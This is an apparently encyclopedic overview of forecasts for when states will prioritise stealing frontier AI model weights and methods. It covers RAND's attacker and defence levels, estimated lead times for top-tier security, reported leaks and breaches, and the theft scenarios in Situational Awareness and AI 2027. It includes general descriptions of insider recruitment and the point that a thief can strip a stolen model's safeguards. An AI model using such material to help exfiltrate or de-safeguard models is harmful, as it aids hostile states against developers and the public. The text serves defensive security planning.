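# Forecasts of when frontier AI models become priority targets for state espionage

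## What makes an AI model a priority target for a state's spies?

A frontier model is at least as capable as the best AI models of its time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train such models at great expense, and several keep them on servers where outsiders can query but not copy them. Governments are interested in these models because they can write software, find security flaws and help with scientific research. Security researchers, scenario writers, forecasters and intelligence officials have tried to predict when a leading state will value one of these models enough to put its best people and largest budgets into stealing it. Their forecasts are hard to compare, partly because they are not all about the same event.

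A model is a priority target if at least one leading state has made that commitment against it. The term excludes much ordinary espionage. Intelligence services routinely spy on technology companies, and a foreign service may watch an AI company for years without ranking the company's best model among the few things the service most wants.

### Model weights

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as "massive matrices" that are mostly stored in the centres where companies train and run their models. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on defences against state attackers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

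*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights because they combine everything that is hard to obtain: computing power, training data and the methods used in training. It cites estimates of thousands of GPU-years of computation for OpenAI's GPT-4 (one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

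A thief who has the weights skips all of that and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). An engineer can memorise the architecture, and RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The main physical obstacle is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, though copying leaves the original in place.

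The published cost of a training run is a poor guide to the value of a model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The time a thief would save may matter more than either figure. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The agenda asserts this without measuring it, and the claim holds best for a thief who is far behind and already has the chips. A state whose own companies trail by six months would gain about six months. The agenda adds that a thief could remove a model's safeguards, so a stolen copy can be more useful for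 some purposes than the version on sale.

Stolen model weights become outdated as newer models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", with algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model. A better training method carries over into several generations of models if the thief has the data, chips and engineers to use it, and it can leak in a short document or a conversation. A state that wants to catch up may therefore target the methods before the weights, or instead of them.

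All of this concerns closed weights, which a developer keeps on its own or contracted servers. Other developers publish their weights. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of these open weights, and a spy agency can simply download them. A thief therefore stands to gain roughly the difference in capability between the best closed model and the best open one. According to *The Front Line of the AI Race*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, former White House adviser David Sacks said on a podcast that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, stealing those models would have gained China very little. But his claim covered only models on the market, and a company's most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not yet released.

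### Attackers and defences

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and access behind an operation. The grade applies to the operation, not the country, so one intelligence service may run many operations at one grade and very few at the grade above. Each grade has a matching security level (SL), the defence meant to stop attacks of that grade. The figures in the table are rough ceilings.

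| Grade | Typical operation | People | Duration | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to thwart amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to thwart most such efforts |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate; also covers insiders, who have fewer resources but better access | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely to thwart syndicates or insiders |
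| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the top institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for forecasting. An OC4 operation has specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical entry, along with a state's legal cover. Such operations are still routine for the top cyber-capable nations, which RAND estimates can run more than 100 a year. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget, uses expertise years ahead of anything public, and draws on access that a state has built up over decades. RAND reserves the OC5 label for the "handful" of operations that the most capable states rank highest.

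Budgets limit how many of the most expensive operations a state can run. RAND cites an allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations by the US Department of Defense in 2020. A single operation at the OC5 budget ceiling would cost more than a quarter of that amount, though the spending might be spread over several years. An AI model becomes a priority target only when it outranks other things the state wants to know, such as a rival's military plans. Forecasting when that will happen therefore also requires forecasting the state's other priorities.

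The cost of an operation also affects which models could qualify. An OC5 operation at full budget would cost between five and thirteen times the reported training costs of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. No state would spend that much just to save on training, but it might if it lacked the chips or know-how to train an equivalent, or if the model had an ability the state could not do without. Forecasters usually name such an ability, called a trigger capability, and automating AI research is a common choice. Thiergart expects that models able to do this would be "one of the most valuable resources on earth". An OC4 operation would cost ten million dollars, far less than any frontier training run, which is a reason to expect routine spying long before a trigger capability appears.

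Two of RAND's caveats make the boundary less clear. The grades are thresholds along a continuum, and actual operations will fall between them. Also, a state that has already paid for its hacking tools and its network of access can reuse them at little extra cost, so one more operation may cost far less than the headline figure. An intelligence service could come close to OC5 without anyone approving a billion dollars.

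RAND is less confident about the highest level of its defensive scale. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except when the model is in production use. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

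RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. It has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements, followed in May 2026. Going from these documents to a working facility would still take further work.

The two scales are easy to confuse. Thiergart described SL5 to her audience as the situation in which "you are the priority target of a nation state cyber effort". Strictly, SL5 describes a level of defence, so a company could reach it and never face an OC5 operation, or face one with only SL2 defences. The second case was the immediate concern when she spoke in May 2025. By her informal estimate, most frontier companies were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 benchmark rules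 out.

### Three events

A forecast that states will "go after" AI models can mean any of three things: a state spies on an AI company at all, it makes a particular model a top priority, in the sense of an OC5 operation, or it succeeds in stealing the weights.

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. As The Cipher Brief recounts, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he was building AI companies in China and pitching investors in Beijing. He took documents, not model weights. On RAND's scale he was an insider, an OC3 threat, and on this account his purpose looks at least as commercial as governmental. Other reported cases also fit the first event only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an infiltration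 of Microsoft's email systems, but Microsoft holds much besides AI that would interest a spy. Distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's, copies some abilities without access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references suggest these were models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks made the weights public, which a spy would want to avoid.

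In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributed the breaches to cybercriminals who took datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement of 9 November, listed model weights among the compromised material. Because Fireworks provides access to open models, the breaches are weak evidence about closed frontier models, but they suggest that thieves can reach some kinds of model weights without a state's resources.

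The three events can happen years apart. Suppose that in 2025 a foreign service recruits an employee of an AI company and receives design documents. In 2028 the company trains a model that can do its engineers' coding work, and the state's leaders assign a thousand specialists to obtain it. The specialists copy the weights in 2030. A forecast that "states will target frontier models by 2028" would be three years late if "target" meant spying, right if it meant making the models a priority, and two years early if it meant theft.

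RAND's definition implies some delay between the second event and the third, because OC5 operations run for years. But if a company's defences are at SL2 or SL3, an ordinary OC4 operation may be enough to steal the weights before any state has made them a top priority. A state might also make a model its highest priority, spend the money and fail to steal it.

### What outsiders can see

The decision to make a model a top priority leaves the least public trace of the three events, because it happens inside a government that has every reason to hide it. RAND reports that many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It also reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Counting only known cases would therefore underestimate how often such operations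 occur.

Investigators can rarely tell from a detected intrusion which of RAND's categories the attacker belongs to. The categories are cumulative, so an OC5 team has every technique available to an OC2 hacker and will use the simpler ones if they work. The attackers behind Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, got in through targeted phishing, a method within reach of far weaker attackers. Investigators may recover the tool an intruder used, but they usually can't learn how many people were behind it or how much priority their superiors gave them. The public record would look the same whether an OC5 operation had failed quietly or none had been attempted, so the lack of a documented case cannot settle whether one has taken place.

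Most published forecasts therefore date something other than when models become priority targets. Many predict when a model will be stolen, since scenario writers can build a story around a theft and its consequences, and a poll or prediction market could be settled if a theft became public. Others predict when stronger defences will be needed. In May 2025, Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, aimed to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, though she wanted the work done in one to two. Some of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 report have called for a national "sprint" towards SL5 in an essay for the think tank IFP.

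The date by which companies are advised to start building defences comes before the expected attack because it allows for lead time, the period needed to build a given level of security once someone has decided to build it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities alone would take years. An analyst who expects the first OC5 operation in 2030 and allows three years for construction will tell companies to start by 2027. Another who expects it in 2028 and allows one year will give the same advice, despite forecasting the operation two years earlier.

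## How soon do security specialists think protection is needed?

Few security specialists have published the year they expect a state to make an AI model a top priority for espionage. They have said much more about when companies should start building defences. That advice depends on estimates of when the defences will be needed and how long they take to build, and specialists disagree by years about the building time.

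### RAND's condition

RAND released an interim version of its study of weight theft in 2023 and the final version in 2024. Sella Nevo, a co-author of both, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* in late 2023 that it was "eminently plausible" that AI models would matter a great deal to national security within two years, for example because someone could misuse one to develop biological weapons. The models of the day did not worry him, but on a "reasonable, even conservative extrapolation" he thought companies were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. His two-year forecast was about when models would matter to national security, which may happen some time before any state assigns a thousand people to stealing one.

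In its final report, RAND (2024) wrote that if "AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years", "sufficient security" would require investment "starting today", on a much larger scale than companies seemed likely to provide. RAND did not name a year by which that security would be needed.

RAND did not attach a probability to the "if" in this sentence, or name a capability that would show that the condition had been met. Someone who expects slow progress could therefore accept the sentence without changing their plans. "A few years" could mean two or six. "Sufficient" depends on the attacker a company has in mind, and RAND declined to say what level of security a model requires, writing that its security levels do not by themselves imply an answer. It said the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and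 whether others can get comparable abilities elsewhere.

Some people in the industry doubted that protecting model weights was worthwhile. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because open-source developers were catching up very quickly. If he was right, closed weights might never need protection from states, since a state could download a model nearly as good. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the open models of 2023 did not pose the biggest risks. He was concerned about the closed frontier models, and said he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held his company's weights.

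RAND judged that a company could carry out most of the measures it listed as urgent within about a year if it made them a priority. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access to them. Measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", and RAND thought it "would be wise" to begin on them soon.

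### Counting back from a date

The advice to start early comes from subtracting the lead time from the date by which a company will need the protection.

Suppose a company will need SL5 by January 2029. If the work takes one year, the company can wait until January 2028 to start. If it takes five, the company should have started in January 2024, before RAND published its final report. Work that begins in January 2027 would end in January 2028 if it takes one year and in January 2032 if it takes five. Two specialists who agree on when the spies will come can therefore recommend start dates four years apart because they disagree on how long the work takes.

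RAND's researchers may have thought that such protection could be needed by about 2029. They wrote of "starting today" in mid-2024, and five years of work from then would end in mid-2029. If they had been sure that nobody would need the protection before 2040, starting in 2035 would have been early enough. This is a rough inference, because they did not write that the need could arise by 2029 and offered the five years only as an example.

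No one knows when a company will need the protection, so a cautious company plans for an early date. It decides what chance of being caught unprotected it will accept, finds the date by which the probability of needing protection reaches that level, and starts early enough to finish by then. For example, if an analyst puts the probability at one in ten by 2029 and one in two by 2034, and the work takes three years, a company that accepts a one-in-two risk can start in 2031. A company that accepts only a one-in-ten risk has to start in 2026. Someone who advises starting now can therefore believe that the most likely date is well into the 2030s, and the advice does not imply that an attack is close.

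Starting early is expensive, however. RAND expected SL5 to require strict limits on how staff use the weights and a rethink of how companies build data centres. Later proposals have tried to separate preparing for SL5 from operating under it.

### How long the work takes

The five-year figure has been repeated more widely than its basis warrants. Jeffrey Ladish repeated it in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024), a few months before RAND published its final report. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and earlier worked on Anthropic's security team. He credited the figure to RAND, described it as the time that "some of the R&D" for SL5 might take, and said he did not know enough to judge whether it was true. He also said that conversations with RAND's researchers had influenced his thinking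 a lot, so his talk and RAND's report amount to one estimate. RAND's wording is also broader than his, since its five years cover developing, implementing and deploying the measures.

Ladish thought it "quite realistic" that the top state actors would heavily prioritise the leading AI companies. He concluded that those companies need SL5, while SL4 might be enough for a company that ranks four hundredth on a state's list. He gave no year. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and doubted that any company would pay this while its competitors did not. On that view, the lead time for SL5 starts only when a government or an industry agreement changes the incentives.

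*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the shortest estimate with a stated starting point. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress is very fast. Dean assumed that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to move a company already at SL3 to SL5 for model weights. He also assumed that AI systems would have superhuman hacking skills, which could help the defenders.

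Dean also changed what the levels mean. His SL5 requires a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC5 attempt to take the weights in under two months. RAND asks only for a system that could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations, but it considers operations that last years. Dean's test demands better odds over a shorter period, so a defence could pass it and still lose the weights to a thief who copied them slowly over a year. His 12 months and RAND's five years may therefore be for somewhat different projects.

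Dean supplemented his own judgement with anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. They broadly agreed that companies would probably need government assistance to implement SL5. He reports "some consensus" that the work would take more than six months and require government help at the highest level of priority. "More than six months" gives only a minimum lead time, since respondents who expected the work to take seven months and those who expected ten years could both have chosen it.

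RAND and the later proposals agree that government help is needed. RAND wrote that achieving every SL5 measure would probably require help from the national security community. It has since set out four ways to divide the work, ranging from government-enforced standards for high-risk developers to self-regulation backed by shared intelligence. Each would take time to set up, which an engineer's estimate of the lead time may not include.

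*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, sets out the fullest plan for government involvement. Nevo argues that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, "we'd still be years away from being able to do so". Under the plan, the White House would coordinate agencies over two to three years, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. The pilot facilities would also serve as emergency shelters for a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The two to three years cover coordination, and the essay does not promise finished data centres by the end of them.

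Nevo wants the government and the companies to have the tools for SL5 ready without having to use them. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force has the same goal on a tighter schedule. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, according to its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (first draft dated March 2026).

This splits the lead time into a long stretch of work that nobody can hurry and a final six months. The long work is constructing buildings to standards like those for rooms that hold classified information, buying suitable hardware and building teams that can vet staff. AI chips are the clearest case. The draft says their security features take years to develop, and that customers must press for them while a manufacturer is still designing the chip. Companies that do this work in advance need only the six months once a threat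 appears, while for the rest the whole lead time starts when they notice the threat.

| Source | Work covered | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Most of the urgent measures | About 1 year | RAND's judgement, if companies give them priority |
| RAND | Measures against the most capable attackers | "e.g., five years" | An example, without a breakdown |
| Ladish | Some of the research for SL5 | Up to 5 years | Taken from RAND |
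| Dean | From SL3 to SL5 for weights | About 12 months | Scenario assumption, with top-priority government help |
| Workshop polls in Dean | Reaching SL5 | More than 6 months | "Some consensus" among security professionals |
| Nevo | Government coordination of a national sprint | 2 to 3 years | Policy proposal |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Making SL5 available | 3 to 4 years, counted from the group's founding in March 2025 | Target |
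| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Switching SL5 on after preparation | 6 months | Target |

These estimates come from people who know one another's work. Nevo co-wrote RAND's reports and the sprint proposal, and the task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. The acknowledgements of both RAND's 2024 report and the draft standard list Clinton, Vijay Bolina (formerly head of security at Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly head of security at Google Cloud). Their agreement that the work takes years is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

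RAND's experts disagree about what it would take to stop the most capable attackers, and whether anything can, and this disagreement matters more. Developers need only enough lead time to reach SL3 if its measures are sufficient against every attacker, but no lead time is long enough if nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### The poll on theft before 2030

The workshop participants also predicted whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports "strong consensus", evidently meaning that most respondents expected a theft, and treats it as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states. He gives no percentage or headcount in his caption and describes the respondents only as security professionals at AI security workshops. People who attend such workshops probably take the threat more seriously than the profession as a whole.

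The question covered theft by any state using any means, so a respondent who thought an ordinary OC4 operation could defeat a company at SL2 would say yes even if they didn't expect any state to make the model a top priority. The poll is therefore better evidence of respondents' views on company security than of their views on states' priorities. The question also set a deadline, so respondents who expected a theft in 2026 would have given the same answer as those who expected one in 2029.

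### Why the SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029

The task force is unusual in attaching years to its advice. Its draft standard uses RAND's figures for an OC5 operation to describe the attackers, and cites no intelligence about when one might begin. The years fit its account of what the attackers would want. The task force says a primary use for SL5 is at an AI company close to fully automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's announcement that it expects automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. It reasons that a model that can automate AI research could improve AI very quickly, giving rival states strong reasons to steal it or stop others from having it.

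The draft assumes, without much argument, that sufficiently capable models will become targets for theft. Its dates are therefore no more reliable than the companies' forecasts about their own products. Company leaders know their research better than outsiders do, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. If automated research does not arrive until 2033, the case for having SL5 ready in 2028 is weaker, although the preparation would still be useful.

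The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government powers. Companies also have to bring outside data into the protected network, and reliably detecting malicious material hidden in that data remains an unsolved research problem. If companies cannot secure long-distance connections between sites, they would have to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several data centres might become impossible. A company racing to train the largest model would find that hard to accept, so the decision to switch SL5 on might come later than the threat justifies.

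### RAND's reports of 2026

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. In August 2026, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argued that companies or governments could already build SL5 facilities for running trained models, using proven technology. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. The facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND proposes them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for general use.

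The design is for a data centre that runs finished models, so it shortens the lead time for only part of the problem. RAND's 2024 report distinguished five settings in which a company has to protect a model, including training, research, and use by the company's own staff. The design does little to protect models during training or research. A state may most want a model that is still in training, or that researchers are still modifying, because it is ahead of anything on sale.

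Methods are harder to protect than weights, and they stay useful to a thief for longer. A July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cites a finding that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief with a year's worth of a leading company's methods could, very roughly, train an equivalent model with a third of the computing power. A company that expects to need protection for its weights in 2029 may need to protect its methods some years earlier, since a secret that leaks in 2026 may still help a rival in 2029.

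Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a company can quickly adopt the measures at the two lowest levels of their scale for protecting methods, which matches RAND's scale for weights. The top two levels would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect some of these measures to need government support and years of preparation. They advise companies that think they might one day need this protection to plan the slowest measures now, but leave each company to judge whether it will.

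Dean's numbers show why vetting takes so long to get right. He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to a leading American company's secrets were spying for the other side, roughly the rate among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person's loyalty is independent of the others', a company that cut this group to 200 people would still have a 63 per cent chance of employing at least one spy, and a company that cut it to 100 would have a 39 per cent chance. Dean thought that a single spy would make his highest level of protection for secrets almost impossible. By his definition, that level fails if more than one kilobyte of the month's ten most important kilobytes gets out, and an employee can memorise that much.

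### What level companies have reached

Outsiders' estimates of company security changed little over the 15 months from February 2024 to May 2025, even though security teams had been growing. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for their weights and thought Google might be at SL3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most companies were finishing SL2 and starting on SL3. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time he spoke.

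None of the three assessments was an audit. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022 and was giving an "informed guess". Dean inferred his levels partly from his assumption that about a thousand employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily work. SL3 requires a company to be able to stop insiders, which is hard when so many staff have access. He expected the American companies to stay at SL2 until 2026, because they gained more from giving their researchers easy access than from restricting it. DeepSeek's publication of strong open models had also made secrecy seem less urgent.

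In a partial update for 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of their scale for methods. This doesn't establish that companies have reached those levels, which concern attackers far less capable than a state. If companies were still around SL3 at the end of 2026, even Dean's optimistic estimate of 12 months would put SL5 at the end of 2027, and only if a government had already made it a top priority.

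### Company policies

AI companies have their own rules for deciding when to tighten security. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND describes such policies as matching a model's abilities and risks to a set of safety requirements. Anthropic's policy sorts models into "AI safety levels", which Ladish explained as the level of ability that should trigger a certain level of control. Under such a policy, the requirement to protect against states takes effect when the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, not on a set date.

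In an essay for IFP, Nevo examined what Google DeepMind and OpenAI then required for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for a model that substantially increased a person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 would stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target but would not be expected to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These examples do not show what either company required for a model that could automate AI research, which is the ability the SL5 Task Force expects to attract states. Companies also revise these policies, so the comparison applies only to the versions Nevo read.

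The draft SL5 standard would leave the same decision to the companies. It applies to "covered models", those that pass an ability threshold the company chooses. A company that chose a high threshold could therefore adopt the standard in full and still delay having to protect any model against a state.

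## Which dates do published scenarios give, and how do they reach them?

Scenario writers name years more readily than security specialists do, because a scenario has to put events in order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario in June 2024. AI 2027 and an account by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI followed in April 2025. All three predict that China will be the main thief and give years between 2025 and 2028, but they attach those years to different events and start from different assumptions.

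### Aschenbrenner's dates for secrets and for weights

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could plausibly arrive by 2027. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had written an internal memo criticising the company's security (Harris and Harris, *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025).

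In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner gave separate dates for algorithmic secrets and model weights. He wrote that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China "in the next 12-24 months" (June 2025 to June 2026). Weights would become decisive when AGI arrived, which he put at 2027 in one passage and "~3-4 years" away (mid-2027 to mid-2028) in another. He saw little harm in a theft of weights before then, because GPT-4's weights were not very useful to a state that lacked the methods behind them.

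Neither date marks when AI becomes a state's top priority. Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. He expected foreign governments to "wake up to AGI" in the next few years, after which AI would become the first priority of every intelligence agency in the world. He imagined them committing billions of dollars and thousands of employees, more than RAND's ceilings for a single OC5 operation. He gave no year, but he wanted companies to be ready for that effort by the time they built AGI, so he presumably expected it by 2027 or 2028.

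### Why he put secrets first

Aschenbrenner's argument relies on methods staying useful for longer than weights. He believed that companies in 2024 were inventing the methods that would lead to AGI. They had trained earlier models mainly on internet text and would soon run out of it, a problem he called the data wall. To get past it, they were developing ways for models to learn from practice and from artificially generated data. He expected the resulting methods to be used in every later training run, including the one that produced AGI.

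He also thought that keeping American methods secret could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, he put the yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms at roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 30 to 100 over three or four years. He guessed that US chip export restrictions had raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold. On these figures, a single year of leaked methods would cancel out the restrictions.

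There was also more to steal than before. Until about 2022 companies published most of what they learned, but the leading companies had since stopped publishing, and Aschenbrenner expected the gap between them and everyone else to widen.

He also thought the secrets were easy to steal. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and said that companies barely checked their backgrounds. A state could learn a great deal by recruiting an employee or listening at parties in San Francisco. His forecast for secrets therefore depends on when the valuable ones come into existence, and hardly at all on when a state decides to spend a billion dollars on getting them.

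Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German physicists then measured the absorption incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and turned from graphite to heavy water. Aschenbrenner, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, says this mistake doomed the German project. If so, keeping the graphite result secret mattered more than four years before anyone had built a bomb.

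AI methods may be harder to keep secret, because rivals can discover them independently. According to Harris and Harris, DeepSeek used three conceptually simple techniques to improve the computing efficiency of its V3 model more than tenfold. They cite this as proof that a few ideas, short enough to explain in a conversation, can save billions of dollars. But DeepSeek published the techniques, and if Chinese companies can find such gains themselves, they have less need of spies, and stolen methods would be worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed.

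### The trigger for stealing weights

In Aschenbrenner's account, model weights go from almost worthless to decisive within a few years, once a model can do the work of AI researchers. He most feared the theft of such a model on the eve of what he called an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. A state that had been far behind could run many copies of the model on its own research and erase the American lead, because it would gain a faster rate of progress as well as a finished product.

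He still wanted work on protecting weights to start in 2024 because he thought it would probably take many years. He reported one unnamed expert's estimate that, even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made them its top priority. Only something close to a government project would bring the odds down to single digits. He also worried about the data centres that run finished models, which he expected to become larger and less well protected than the training centres.

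The date for weights depends on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published two months after Aschenbrenner's forecast, objects that the case for AGI by 2027 relies on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI came in 2035 instead, the date for weights would move back by about eight years. The date for secrets would probably move too, since the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner feared losing in 2025 were the ones he thought led directly to AGI. His argument that secrets need protection before weights would still apply, but his window of 12 to 24 months would no longer hold.

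### How AI 2027 arrives at February 2027

AI 2027 describes a theft in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for general readers. They wrote one period at a time, each starting from the end of the last, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Dean's security supplement explains the assumptions about defences.

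In AI 2027, the companies begin at SL2. In early 2025 the most damaging thing a spy could steal is algorithmic secrets. By early 2026 OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone, and a thief who took Agent-1's weights could speed up China's research by nearly as much. Kokotajlo's team and Aschenbrenner both tie the threat to how much a model can help with AI research, but Kokotajlo's team sets a much lower threshold. Weights become worth stealing when a model makes researchers noticeably faster, well before it can replace them.

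This also gives companies a reason to improve their defences. Dean assumes that Chinese companies are about six months behind. That gap matters more once AI speeds up research, because the leading company can use its better model to pull further ahead. He therefore expects the leading American companies to reach SL3 for weights during 2026, mainly by restricting the high-capacity internet connections that leave their data centres.

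In the story, China's leader, who has so far distrusted software companies, commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026, when China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The government makes its companies share their methods and begins moving chips and researchers to one protected site. Its intelligence agencies "double down" on their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. This is the closest the story comes to a state making a model a priority target, and it happens more than half a year before the theft.

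The agencies think they can succeed with help from their spies, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that may be better protected, and they decide to wait.

A rough calculation shows why China might wait to steal a model. Agent-1 initially raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 50 per cent, while Agent-2, in January 2027, raises it by 200 per cent. If only that extra speed mattered, Agent-2 would be worth four times as much. China should then wait as long as its chance of stealing Agent-2 is more than a quarter of its chance of stealing Agent-1, for example if the chance falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The calculation leaves out the months of faster research that China gives up by waiting, so the drop it could accept is smaller. But a state that expected many opportunities would have no reason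 to wait and would steal Agent-1 in 2026. The theft comes in 2027 partly because the scenario assumes that China would get only one good chance.

In AI 2027, China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Dean's supplement allows up to a month for the US government to find out. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it waited too long to place its spies. Chinese spies had been inside OpenBrain for years, so China's quick success after mid-2026 depends on access it acquired long before it made the weights a priority.

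The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain responds by moving to SL4 for weights. Based on his 12-month estimate, SL5 would follow around the end of 2027. He expects China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States, because it centralised its research earlier and fears American sabotage.

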